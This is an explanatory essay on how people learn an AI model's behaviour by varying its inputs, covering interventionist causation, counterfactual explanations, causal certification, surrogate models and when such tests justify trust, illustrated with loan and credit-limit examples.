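# Learning how an AI model behaves by changing its inputs, and when this justifies trusting its outputs

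## What is a causal mental model of an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from past examples how to turn inputs into an output, such as a diagnosis, a price or a loan decision. Most people who use these models, or are affected by their decisions, cannot see inside them, but they can often change the inputs and watch how the output changes. Someone who does this forms a causal mental model, which is an internal picture of which inputs change the output, in what direction and under what conditions. People use these pictures to decide how much to trust an AI model, though doing so is only sometimes justified.

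Suppose Nadia wants a loan, and the lender's website has an eligibility checker that lets visitors try different entries before they apply. The form asks for income, age, monthly debt payments, postcode and years in the current job. An AI model trained on the lender's past loans then outputs "approve" or "decline". Nadia enters her details and gets a decline. She raises the income entry from £30,000 to £36,000, changes nothing else, and gets an approval. She restores her true income and adds ten years to her age, and still gets a decline. Finally, she restores her true age and enters the postcode of a friend across town, and gets an approval.

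Each entry on the form is an input variable, a piece of information that a user can set to different values. The approval or refusal is the output. Nadia made an intervention when she set her income to a different value and held the other inputs fixed to see whether the output would change. Each intervention answers a what-if question about what the output would have been if some input had been different. After three interventions, she has begun to learn how the model behaves. More income helps, her postcode counts against her, and being ten years older makes no difference for someone with her income and debts. Age might matter a good deal for an applicant with other entries.

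### Between the controls and the machinery

The idea of a mental model comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* describe it as a person's internal representation of a system, formed through interaction and shaped partly by what the person already knew and expected. Researchers study these representations through interviews, thinking aloud, drawings, card sorting and prediction tests. Sanchez and colleagues warn that each method relies on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. If one researcher asked Nadia for her theory of the lender and another asked her to predict its next ten decisions, they might well attribute different mental models to her. A wrong mental model can also cause harm. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that an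 AI coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and so sends secrets to an outside company.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) divides mental models into two main kinds. A person with a functional model knows how to use a system but does not know in detail how it works. A structural model includes how and why the system works, which helps when something goes wrong. For example, knowing how to use a computer is not enough to fix one that will not switch on.

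Nadia's picture falls between these two descriptions. She knows more than how to fill in the form but nothing about the calculation behind it. She has a picture of how the outputs depend on the inputs. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, treat this kind of picture as the normal case. They point out that a person can have a good mental model of a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamics of refrigeration, but the model must let the person work out what would happen if the settings were different. Similarly, most people could predict fairly well which social media posts a large language model (a program that learned to process text from enormous amounts of it) would label as political, even though its internal workings have nothing in common with their own.

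An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues suggests that the boundaries are not sharp. They gave 62 people an internet radio service that chose songs with an adjustable recommender. Half had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The other half had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, including how it used word statistics to find similar artists. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which of four actions would work best to get more music by artists like the Beatles. These are what-if questions about inputs and outputs, so the test measured the middle ground, even though half of the second group's training was about the recommender's inner workings. The second group scored higher on the first day and again on the fifth, and neither group's average changed significantly over the days of use in between. Learning how a system works inside can evidently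 improve people's understanding of how it behaves. Ordinary use may add little to that understanding, although listening to the radio for a few hours is very different from deliberately changing one input at a time.

### Three questions about one refusal

Nadia can ask what made the model decline her, what makes people fail to repay loans, and whether the refusal was correct, meaning that she would have failed to repay. These questions are easy to confuse, but she can answer only the first with her tests.

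Changing the postcode flipped the output, so the postcode affects what the model does for an applicant with Nadia's other entries. This doesn't show that living at her address makes anyone default. Perhaps many people in her district have insecure jobs, and the model learned to use the postcode as a proxy for job insecurity. In that case, moving across town would change the model's output but not her ability to repay. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez distinguishes two aims. A person may want to know what caused a particular prediction, whether or not the features behind it are causally connected to the outcome in the world. Or they may want to use a model to find causes in the world, in which case the features it picks up must reflect how the world works.

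Whether the refusal was right is a separate question. The model may have relied on a poor proxy and still been correct, if Nadia is about to lose her job. Or it may have relied on income, which does help people repay, and been wrong because she has savings that the form doesn't record. Conversely, Páez observes that knowing a cat detector nearly always spots cats gives a reason to expect its next answer to be correct, but doesn't explain how it reached that answer.

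Some evidence suggests that understanding a system better does not make people better at catching its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that sometimes offered suggestions with deliberate spelling or grammar errors. Some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the longer video scored higher on questions about the system, but they accepted more flawed suggestions per word and handed in letters with more errors. The researchers suspect that they trusted the assistant too much. The sample is small, and in an eight-person pilot study the difference went the other way, so the result is a reason not to assume a benefit, but it does not prove harm.

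Páez also objects to the word "causal". Some theories tie causation to physical processes, such as the transfer of energy when two particles collide. On these theories, talk of causes in a neural network is only an analogy, because its layers pass numbers to each other. He allows that theories built on what-if dependence suit neural networks better, and Nadia needs only that kind of dependence. The usual choice is the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect.

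### Understanding as an ability

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, offer a standard for judging how good Nadia's picture of the model is, although they devised it for science. They hold that understanding something means being able to make correct what-if inferences about it: what would have happened had things been different, what would happen if someone changed them, and how to bring about a desired result. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, since a person may answer many such questions or few, precisely or roughly. They also hold that explanations address contrasts. Nadia wants to know why the model declined her rather than approving her, and the useful answer is something that makes the difference between the two outcomes.

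According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, observers judge a person's mental model by the person's answers, never the reverse. The right model may well make the correct answers possible, but having it is not the same as understanding. The everyday idea of understanding an AI system seems to be similar. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what understanding an AI system meant to them, without mentioning prediction, and most brought up predictability.

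Páez accepts the emphasis on ability but objects to the demand for truth, because many statements about what would have happened can't be checked. This objection is strong for history or climate but much weaker for a program that a user can run again. Nadia can predict the program's answer for an income of £33,000, then enter that income and see whether she was right. If a model gives varying answers to the same input, she would have to enter it several times. But rerunning the program can't answer her what-if questions about the world, such as whether she would have kept up the payments.

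She cannot expect her mental model to be right everywhere. Researchers build simple models, called surrogates, to imitate complex ones. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would equal the original, so there would be no need for both. A mental model small enough for a person to keep in mind will leave things out, so it makes sense to ask over what range of inputs it gives the right answers.

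### The feeling of understanding

Three tests may leave Nadia feeling that she understands the lender. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, calls this feeling the sense of understanding. He grants that it is useful, because it helps people recognise when they know enough to stop looking, but it is a poor measure of how much they understand. He describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices. The participants then wrote out how some of the devices worked, answered an expert's question and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again after each step. Their ratings dropped sharply as they discovered how little they could explain. People were far better at judging their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures.

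People mistake knowing how to operate a thing for knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, had 329 students rate their understanding of 41 devices, from staplers to cars. Students who saw a photograph of the whole object gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7. Those who saw it opened up or in pieces gave 4.22, although their photographs contained more information about the mechanism. A web form with five boxes also hides the mechanism behind it. The same effect occurs with AI systems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently feel they understand a model less when asked to apply what they have understood about it.

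Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both the feeling and the ability. Their 200 participants saw line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes according to local peaks and troughs. Coloured highlighting was meant to show which part of each chart the decision rested on, and the researchers made it accurate for some groups and partly wrong for others. Participants completed 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 rounds of forward simulation, a test in which a person predicts the model's output for a new input.

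| How far the highlighting matched the true region | Average share of correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Share who agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

In the two groups with the worst highlighting, well over a third of people said they understood the system, though their group predicted its decisions barely better than chance. Some people could also predict the decisions without being able to name the rule behind them. With fully accurate highlighting, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, but only 12 of them could name the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. The researchers say some of this may be due to the difficulty of putting an abstract pattern into words. Still, someone who predicts well using a different rule from the model's is likely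 to go wrong when the two rules give different answers, and testing them on familiar cases will not reveal the problem.

### From tests to trust

When people feel they understand a system better, they also tend to trust it more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96, and their ratings of trust also rose. An explanation can raise both ratings without making the system correct more often. A discussion of trust therefore needs some terms that do not depend on how people feel.

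| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer against which someone can check an output | Whether a borrower did repay |
| Reliability | How often a model's outputs are right over a stated range of cases | Of 1,000 applicants whom the model approved last year, 940 have kept up their payments |
| Reliance | Acting on an output, whether or not there is good reason to | A loan officer turns Nadia away because the screen shows "decline" |
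| Justified trust | Willingness to rely on outputs that rests on good evidence of their reliability | The officer follows the screen after checking how its past decisions turned out for similar applicants |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the cases a model learned from or faced in testing and the cases it now meets | The model learned from loans made in good years, and a recession has begun |

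Reliability is defined over a range of cases, which is easy to overlook. A lender finds out whether the people it approves repay, but never whether the people it turned away would have, so the figure of 940 in 1,000 applies only to approvals and not to refusals like Nadia's. Philosophers disagree about what, besides a good record, might be needed to justify trust.

Nadia has no record to look at. If her tests are to give her a reason to trust the model, she has to reason roughly as follows. Her interventions show her which inputs change the output, and from them she forms a picture of how the model behaves in general. She compares this picture with her background causal knowledge, which is whatever she already has good reason to believe about causes in the setting where the model is used. For example, she may have good reason to believe that people with more money left at the end of the month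 find it easier to repay. If the two agree, her picture is coherent with what she knows, and she concludes that the model's outputs are worth relying on.

Any of these steps can fail. A change to one entry may mislead her about what the model responds to, three tests are very few, and her beliefs about why people default may be wrong. The step from coherence to trust is the most vulnerable. Coherence compares what drives the model with what drives repayment, but a model can weigh all the sensible factors in the sensible direction and still set its cutoff too high or too low.

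## How can changing an input show what caused an output?

Nadia's tests rest on an idea of causation that James Woodward set out in detail in 2003. A direct cause is one that doesn't work through any other variable under consideration. In Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y, within a set of variables that includes both, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. In the loan case, X could be income, Y the decision, and the set everything on the form plus the decision. Because the definition includes probabilities, it also covers models that can give different outputs for the same input.

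Under this wording, the intervention has to be possible, but nobody has to carry it out. The other variables can stay fixed at any values, including ones the applicant didn't enter.

### Setting a value and observing one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a notation for interventions. He describes a system with one equation for each variable, showing how its value depends on the others. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y once someone has set X to x. It can differ from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x.

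*Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a barometer to show how something can predict an outcome without causing it. Changes in atmospheric pressure move the needle and also bring storms, so the reading predicts the weather. But moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather, because it breaks the link between the needle and the pressure. Similarly, suppose a lender's model considers savings but not age, and older applicants tend to have more savings. Its records might show that it approved 60% of applicants over fifty and 30% of those under thirty. Someone who only read the records could conclude that the model uses age. But changing only the age on every application would not change any of the decisions.

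Woodward lists four conditions that a change to X must meet to count as an intervention. The change must be the only thing that determines X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not result from something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were. These conditions are hard to meet in medical research. A patient who receives a drug may recover because they expect to, even if the drug does nothing, which breaks the second condition. Researchers also have to compare different people, because the same patient can't both take the drug and not take it.

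Nadia has neither problem. The model receives a number and has no expectations about it. She can enter the same application twice with only the income different, then enter the first version again. Everything else can stay the same when the income changes, but sometimes something hidden changes too. The website might count a visitor's attempts, or the lender might update the model overnight. Re-entering the first version can reveal this, since a different answer would show that something besides her entries had changed.

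The form may also block some combinations of inputs, such as an age of 20 with 15 years in the same job. Nadia can still test whether age matters by setting the years in the job to one and then varying the age. But if the form had one box for age and another for date of birth, and required them to match, no test could separate their effects. Baumgartner shows in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that Woodward's view of such cases has shifted. On the reading that best fits what Woodward intended in 2003, the claim that either box is a direct cause is false. By 2008 Woodward regarded such claims as ill-defined. In practice, it makes sense to treat the two boxes as one input.

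### When one change at a time is not enough

A smaller example is a model with three yes-or-no inputs. It approves anyone with both a high income and high savings, and anyone with a favoured postcode. Tom has none of these, so the model declines him.

| Income | Savings | Postcode | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ordinary | Decline (Tom) |
| High | Low | Ordinary | Decline |
| Low | High | Ordinary | Decline |
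| Low | Low | Favoured | Approve |
| High | High | Ordinary | Approve |
| High | Low | Favoured | Approve |
| Low | High | Favoured | Approve |
| High | High | Favoured | Approve |

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that affect the output only in combination. Suppose Tom changes his income, savings and postcode in three separate tests, and only the postcode flips the output. If he then raises his income and savings together, he also gets an approval, though he might well have concluded from the first three tests that the lender considers only where people live.

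Income is a cause of the decision by Woodward's definition, because changing it changes the decision when savings are held at high and the postcode at ordinary. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) applies the definition more narrowly, holding the other inputs at their actual values. On that version, Tom's income was only part of a cause, together with his savings, because a higher income by itself would not have changed his refusal. Woodward's version suits someone who wants to know whether the model ever responds to income, while Baron's suits Tom, who wants to know why it declined him.

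Changing one input at a time can also miss every cause of an output. Suppose an applicant has a high income, high savings and a favoured postcode. Her income and savings would still earn an approval without the favoured postcode, and the postcode would still earn one without the high income or the high savings. No single change flips the output, so she could wrongly conclude that nothing on the form caused her approval. Geneticists face the same difficulty when one group of genes takes over after another stops working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they switch off the backup genes first and then vary the genes of interest. The applicant can do the same by changing the postcode to an ordinary one and then varying the income.

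Trying every combination is easy with three yes-or-no inputs, but each added input doubles the number of combinations. With 20 inputs, changing each one alone takes 20 tests beyond the starting case, changing every pair takes another 190, and changing every group of three takes another 1,140. Testing all 1,048,576 combinations at ten seconds each would take Nadia about four months of nonstop work. A program running a thousand tests a second would finish in under 18 minutes, but with 40 inputs it would need about 35 years.

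One shortcut is to test an input on many different applicants and compare the overall results. *Null importance* (2026) defines an input's causal relevance as the largest difference that setting it to one value rather than another can make to the distribution of outputs:

$$R = \sup_{x,\,x'} D\big(P(Y \mid do(X=x)),\; P(Y \mid do(X=x'))\big)$$

D measures how far apart two distributions are. In the three-input model, income has some relevance as long as some applicants have high savings and an ordinary postcode, so this approach would find what Tom's three tests missed. But opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a fraud detector flags an order if exactly one of the billing and delivery addresses is abroad, and half of all orders go abroad. The detector then flags half the orders whether someone sets every billing address to abroad or to home. The billing address has zero relevance on this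 measure, although changing it reverses the result for every order.

### The smallest change that flips the output

Many people can't try different inputs themselves, and those who can may not know where to start. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations tell people what change would have altered the decision. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. Such explanations don't describe the model's inner workings, but Wachter and colleagues wanted them to help people understand a decision, contest it or learn what to change next time.

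The method looks for the smallest change to the applicant's entries that gives the desired output. Call the original entries x, the altered entries x′, the model f and the desired output y′. A computer searches for the x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is large when the model's output for the altered entries is far from the desired output. The second is the distance between the original entries and the altered ones. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time to give the first term more weight, until the model's output is close enough to the desired one. Because a search can stop at a mediocre answer, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

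It is not obvious how to measure distance when one input is in pounds and another in years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and adding up the results:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

If this deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for savings, an extra £5,000 counts as 0.5 for income and 2.5 for savings. Adding the absolute differences, rather than their squares, also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes the answers easier to understand.

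The answer depends heavily on the choice of distance measure. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. One student with slightly above-average predicted grades had a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39.0.

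| How the search measured distance | New grade average | New LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, with no adjustment for scale | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for how much each input varies | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Absolute differences, divided by the median absolute deviation | 3.1 (no change) | 34.0 |

Every row covers the same student and the same network, but the first answer puts nearly all the weight on earlier grades, while the last doesn't change them at all. The first measure also gave another student a grade average of −1.6, which nobody could have.

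The same problem is worse with images. A well-known way to fool an image classifier is to change many pixels slightly, so that the picture looks the same to a person but gets a different label. This is essentially the same search, as Wachter and colleagues point out. The altered pictures seem to fall just outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that finding a case that could really occur is at least as important as finding one close to the original.

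### What a list of smallest changes leaves out

In the law school example, the altered entries changed the race of the two Black students to white, which shows that race affected their predictions. Race stayed the same for the three white students. Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to a decision, because each altered entry shows only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

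Baron turns this warning into a general argument. Suppose a bank gives a rejected applicant a list of the smallest changes that would have reversed its decision. The applicant would naturally infer that the inputs on the list caused the refusal. Baron tests this inference against Woodward's definition of a cause. If an item on the list changes one input and flips the output while the other inputs keep their actual values, that input is a cause. If an item changes several inputs, Baron treats them as a single combined variable. Changing that variable flips the output, so the inputs are jointly a cause and each is part of it. This works even for very large groups, which matters because changing a single input is rarely enough in practice and many searches return changes to 20 or more inputs. Such a list therefore always contains genuine causal information, a guarantee Baron calls basic causal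 certification.

A group of inputs that changes the output can include some that don't matter. If Tom changed his income, his savings and his favourite colour, he would get an approval, but his favourite colour had nothing to do with it. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses a formal definition by Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, under which a group counts as a cause only if no smaller group within it would also change the output. A search that stops early might not meet this condition, but one that finds the smallest change always does, because putting Tom's favourite colour back would make the change smaller and still get him approved.

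Baron's second standard, complete causal certification, is a guarantee that the list includes every cause. Lists of smallest changes don't meet this standard. Suppose that only two altered applications would flip the output, a close one that changes input A and a more distant one that changes input B. A search for the smallest change returns only the first. But Woodward's definition sets no limit on how large a change may be, so B is also a cause, and the list omits it.

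Tom's case can produce two different lists, both true, depending on how much a change of postcode counts. If a change to any of his three inputs counts as 1, the postcode is the shortest route to an approval, and the list leaves out income and savings. The list contains income and savings but not the postcode if a change of postcode counts as 3.

A dishonest bank could exploit this. Baron imagines an applicant called Alex, who suspects that the model turned him down because of his race. The bank has designed its distance measure so that whenever changing an applicant's race would flip the output, a change to some other input that also flips it counts as closer. Race then never appears on anyone's list. Every statement Alex receives is correct, but he cannot tell from them whether he has grounds for a complaint. An honest bank could also leave race off the list, because designers often exclude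 changes that people cannot make, knowing that applicants don't want to be told they should have been born different.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied answers, which makes such omissions less likely but cannot rule them out. If the bank let him, Alex could learn more by testing race directly. One test would show whether changing only his race would change the decision in his case. But race might matter only in combination with another input, such as income. For a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs, proving that race never affects the decision would mean comparing 524,288 pairs of applications that differ only in race.

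Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would be an explicitly complete list of the decision's causes, separating inputs that were causes on their own from those that were parts of a larger cause. Since this could be very long, Baron suggests a searchable database. The second list would contain practical advice, found through the kind of search that Wachter and colleagues propose. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs the first list, because the second can omit causes. For example, if an applicant owes 200,000 and the model would approve her only if she had no debt, her debt belongs on the first list but isn't useful advice for the second.

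A general rule may be a more compact way to present the first list. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs both a causal equation and individual what-if statements that follow from it. For Tom's lender, one sentence about income, savings and postcodes replaces all eight rows of the table. Working out such a rule from a handful of tests is a separate problem.

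The main obstacle to the first list is the amount of computation it requires. Baron admits that nobody has shown that the calculation is feasible. According to Reyd and colleagues, finding causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their approximate method tries the most promising combinations of changes first. For each new problem, someone has to design a way to estimate how close each combination comes to flipping the output. This would be easier if a lender displayed a score instead of only "approve" or "decline". The method finds many of the causes in small test systems, but because it skips combinations, it cannot give Alex the necessary guarantee that there were no other causes. The University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a research project that Baron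 now leads to develop new ways of explaining AI decisions along these lines.

### Does a trained model have causes at all?

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, thinks it is imprecise to speak of causes in trained models. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and a function is an abstract object, like a specification that many computers can carry out. Electrical events inside a computer cause one another, but in his view they are not the model. A faulty computer may display the wrong answer, but the function still has the same value for that input. Páez's objection to the word "causal" depended on theories that tie causation to physical processes. Buijsman's objection goes further, because it implies that a model is not the kind of thing to which causation can apply.

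Baron cannot easily dismiss this. He accepts that if 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than one and itself, but he denies that this is a causal fact, because mathematical objects don't cause anything. If a trained model is a mathematical object, what-if statements about it should not count as causal either, even when they are true. Researchers do not always notice this tension. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) calls its subject "a causal problem" in its full title, then describes a model as a function from inputs to a number.

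Buijsman's own proposal keeps nearly all of the method. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a model's input still meet them. The new value no longer depends on whatever determined the old one, it affects the output only through the function, and a careful tester can keep it independent of the other inputs. The changes then show that the output depends on the input, in the sense that the output would have been different if the input had been. To make sense of such statements in mathematics, he draws on earlier work that Baron co-wrote. The same idea applies to training. When face recognition systems proved much less accurate for people with darker skin, engineers traced the gap to training data of mostly lighter-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced the gap considerably.

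If dependence is enough for explanation, it is harder to say why explanations should run only from inputs to outputs. Nadia's income helps to explain the refusal, but the refusal doesn't explain her income. Yet people can often work backwards through an equation, and Wachter's search similarly calculates an input from a desired output. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward discusses the same difficulty with the moon and the tides. A physicist can calculate the tides from the moon's pull, or the moon's pull from the tides. The explanation runs from the moon's pull to the tides because a possible intervention on the moon's pull would change the tides, whereas no intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull.

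Buijsman's answer relies on the order in which a program runs. Any computer that runs the model must take in the input before calculating the output, and overwriting the output halfway through would leave the input the same. This seems right, but, as he accepts, it gets the direction from the causal order of events in real computers, so his account of models without causes still needs causes in the machines that run them.

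The objection has little force against Nadia's tests for the same reason. She types digits into a website, a computer processes them, and a word appears on her screen. These are physical events, not steps in an abstract function, so changing the digits is an intervention in Woodward's full sense. Tom's tests and Baron's argument about missing inputs work even if "caused" means only that the output would have been different had the input been different.

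The distinction does matter when the machine doesn't compute the function correctly. Suppose the lender's website drops the last digit of any income above £99,999. If someone raises their income entry from £99,000 to £100,000, the model receives £10,000 and could refuse an application it would have approved. The higher entry would have caused the refusal, even though the trained model doesn't penalise high incomes. An applicant has to deal with the website, bugs included, but an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the model also has to check that the website runs it correctly.

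## When do separate tests add up to a general picture?

From her three tests, Nadia knows how the loan model treats three applications. To predict what it would do with an application she hasn't tried, she needs a general rule that fits those results. That rule can be wrong even if all three results are accurate.

Suppose Nadia next looks at a credit card. The issuer's model sets the credit limit at 0.3 times income for incomes up to £50,000, and at £15,000 for any higher income. She doesn't know this. She enters incomes of £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, and gets limits of £6,000, £9,000 and £12,000. She concludes that the limit is always 0.3 times income, which fits all three results exactly. For an income of £80,000, her rule gives £24,000, but the model gives £15,000.

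Twenty more tests between £20,000 and £40,000 would only make her more confident in the wrong rule. One test at £80,000 would show that the rule fails, but not where it starts to fail. Her four results would fit a model in which the limit rises to £15,000 and then stays there, but also one that follows her rule up to £70,000 and then drops to £15,000. A test at £60,000 would distinguish the two, because the first model gives £15,000 there and the second gives £18,000.

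### What makes a rule explanatory

Woodward's 2003 account of causes also defines explanation. An explanation of why Y has the value y needs a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y when an intervention sets X to x, and must correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other value of X.

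In 2022, Buijsman adapted this definition to algorithms. Call the algorithm b, the actual input X₁ and the permitted error δ. A rule G explains the output if there is some other input X₂ for which all of the following hold:

$$|G(X_1)-b(X_1)|\le\delta,\qquad |G(X_2)-b(X_2)|\le\delta,\qquad b(X_1)\ne b(X_2)$$

Nadia's rule easily meets this standard. It explains why an income of £30,000 earns a limit of £9,000 rather than £6,000, even though it fails at £80,000. But the definition sets only a minimum, which can be too low for numerical outputs. With a permitted error of £500, the "rule" that everyone gets £6,300 would match limits of £6,000 and £6,600, although it doesn't relate the limit to anything. Requiring the two outputs to differ by more than twice the permitted error would exclude such rules.

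Buijsman insists on a rule because a what-if statement alone may explain very little. Someone who asks why a baseball broke a window learns something from hearing that a slower ball would not have broken it, because they can infer that a ball breaks glass only above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but that statement alone would baffle anyone who can't work out the physics.

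Some programs that produce rules leave a similar gap. Buijsman discusses one called LORE. It might report that a model refuses clerks under 26 who have no car and an income of 800, and separately that the model would approve them if their income were above 900. Neither statement covers an income of 850.

### Better and worse rules

A list of every possible income and the resulting limit would satisfy the definition without error, but hardly anyone would learn much from it. Buijsman therefore judges the depth of an explanation by its abstraction, scope and accuracy.

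Abstraction concerns the terms used to state a rule. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "it pecked because the light was red" is a better explanation than "because the light was scarlet", since "red" also covers other shades. But a rule can be too abstract. If the pigeon also pecks when someone offers it food or tickles its chin, "it pecked because something stimulated it" covers all these cases but is less informative about the red light. Buijsman prefers the most abstract terms that include nothing irrelevant to the case. One image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" is a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels if the classifier makes the same mistake with other mostly yellow pictures.

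Scope is the range of cases that a rule covers, which can include other models. An image classifier learned to recognise a fish called the tench by looking for fingers, because anglers like to hold up their catch for photographs. The fingers were a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. A general rule about shortcuts also helps explain why a recruitment model might reject women for engineering jobs. It suggests remedies too, such as adding photographs of tench without hands to the classifier's training data.

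Accuracy is how closely the rule matches the model. Nadia's rule has no error up to an income of £50,000. If she can tolerate an error of £1,000, it works up to about £53,300. These three virtues can conflict. Buijsman suggests that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and slightly more accurate one, but he doesn't say how much accuracy is worth giving up.

### Response curves and their average

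Nadia tested different incomes while keeping her own details in the other boxes. Customers with other details might face a different rule. To find out, an analyst can draw an individual response curve for each of many customers. A program moves one customer's income through a range of values, leaves the other entries alone and plots the model's output. The average of these curves is a partial dependence plot. For n customers, its height at income x is

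$$PD(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,z_i)$$

where f is the model and zᵢ stands for all of customer i's other entries.

Imagine that the card issuer caps new customers at £15,000 and long-standing customers at £30,000, and has equal numbers of each.

| Income | Limit for new customers | Limit for long-standing customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| £80,000 | £15,000 | £24,000 | £19,500 |
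| £120,000 | £15,000 | £30,000 | £22,500 |

At an income of £80,000, the average curve gives a limit that no customer would get. The issuer could use that average to estimate its total lending, but it would mislead an individual customer.

Averaging can even make an input seem irrelevant, as it did with the billing address in the fraud detector. Suppose a model forecasts the change in a shop's sales of each product by multiplying x by z. Here x is how many degrees warmer than usual the day is, and z is +1 for ice creams and −1 for soups. If the shop sells as many kinds of soup as of ice cream, the average forecast is

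$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}(-x)=0$$

The partial dependence plot for temperature is therefore flat, although temperature affects the forecast for every product.

Half of the individual curves slope upwards and half slope downwards, which immediately reveals the problem. The analyst has to label the curves to see which products are in each half. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces a plot of how a model's wine ratings vary with pH, a measure of acidity. Each wine has its own curve, blue for high alcohol and red for low, and a black line shows the average. Readers can check whether the effect of acidity depends on alcohol only because somebody thought to colour the curves by alcohol. The plot describes only the model's ratings, not what would happen to a wine if a winemaker changed its acidity.

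### Surrogates that are "causal enough"

An analyst would need many curves to describe a model with many inputs. The analyst can instead run the model on many cases and fit a single simpler model, called a surrogate, to the results. The surrogate might be a short decision tree. A tree with two branches would be enough for the original card model. One branch would set the limit at 0.3 times income for incomes below £50,000, and the other would set it at £15,000 for all other incomes.

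In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that surrogate models are the best way to understand a complex system. He compares them to subway maps, which distort distances and tunnel routes but must show the right lines, stations and interchanges. A good surrogate must match the original closely enough, state its limits clearly, and be easy for its intended users to follow. He thinks people who only adjust inputs and watch the outputs can form only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base". In his view, real what-if reasoning requires knowing how the model works.

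In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adds several objections to relying on individual what-if results. Methods that search for these results may return drastically different ones after tiny changes to the starting case, and researchers have rarely tested whether ordinary users understand them. More fundamentally, the results show how to change the output but not why it changes. They also tend to treat the inputs as independent of one another, though inputs are often related.

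Nadia found that raising only the income on her loan application would turn the model's refusal into an approval. But if she raises her income by moving to a better-paid job, her years in the current job fall to zero, and the model might still decline her. Her test was right about the model, but before she can use the result as advice, she needs to know how changing one input would change the others in her life.

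Páez concludes that a surrogate should be "causal enough" for a user to understand how its parts depend on one another. Scientists might need a detailed causal map, while other users could need only a few variables and tolerate some spurious correlations. He leaves the exact form of such surrogates to further research.

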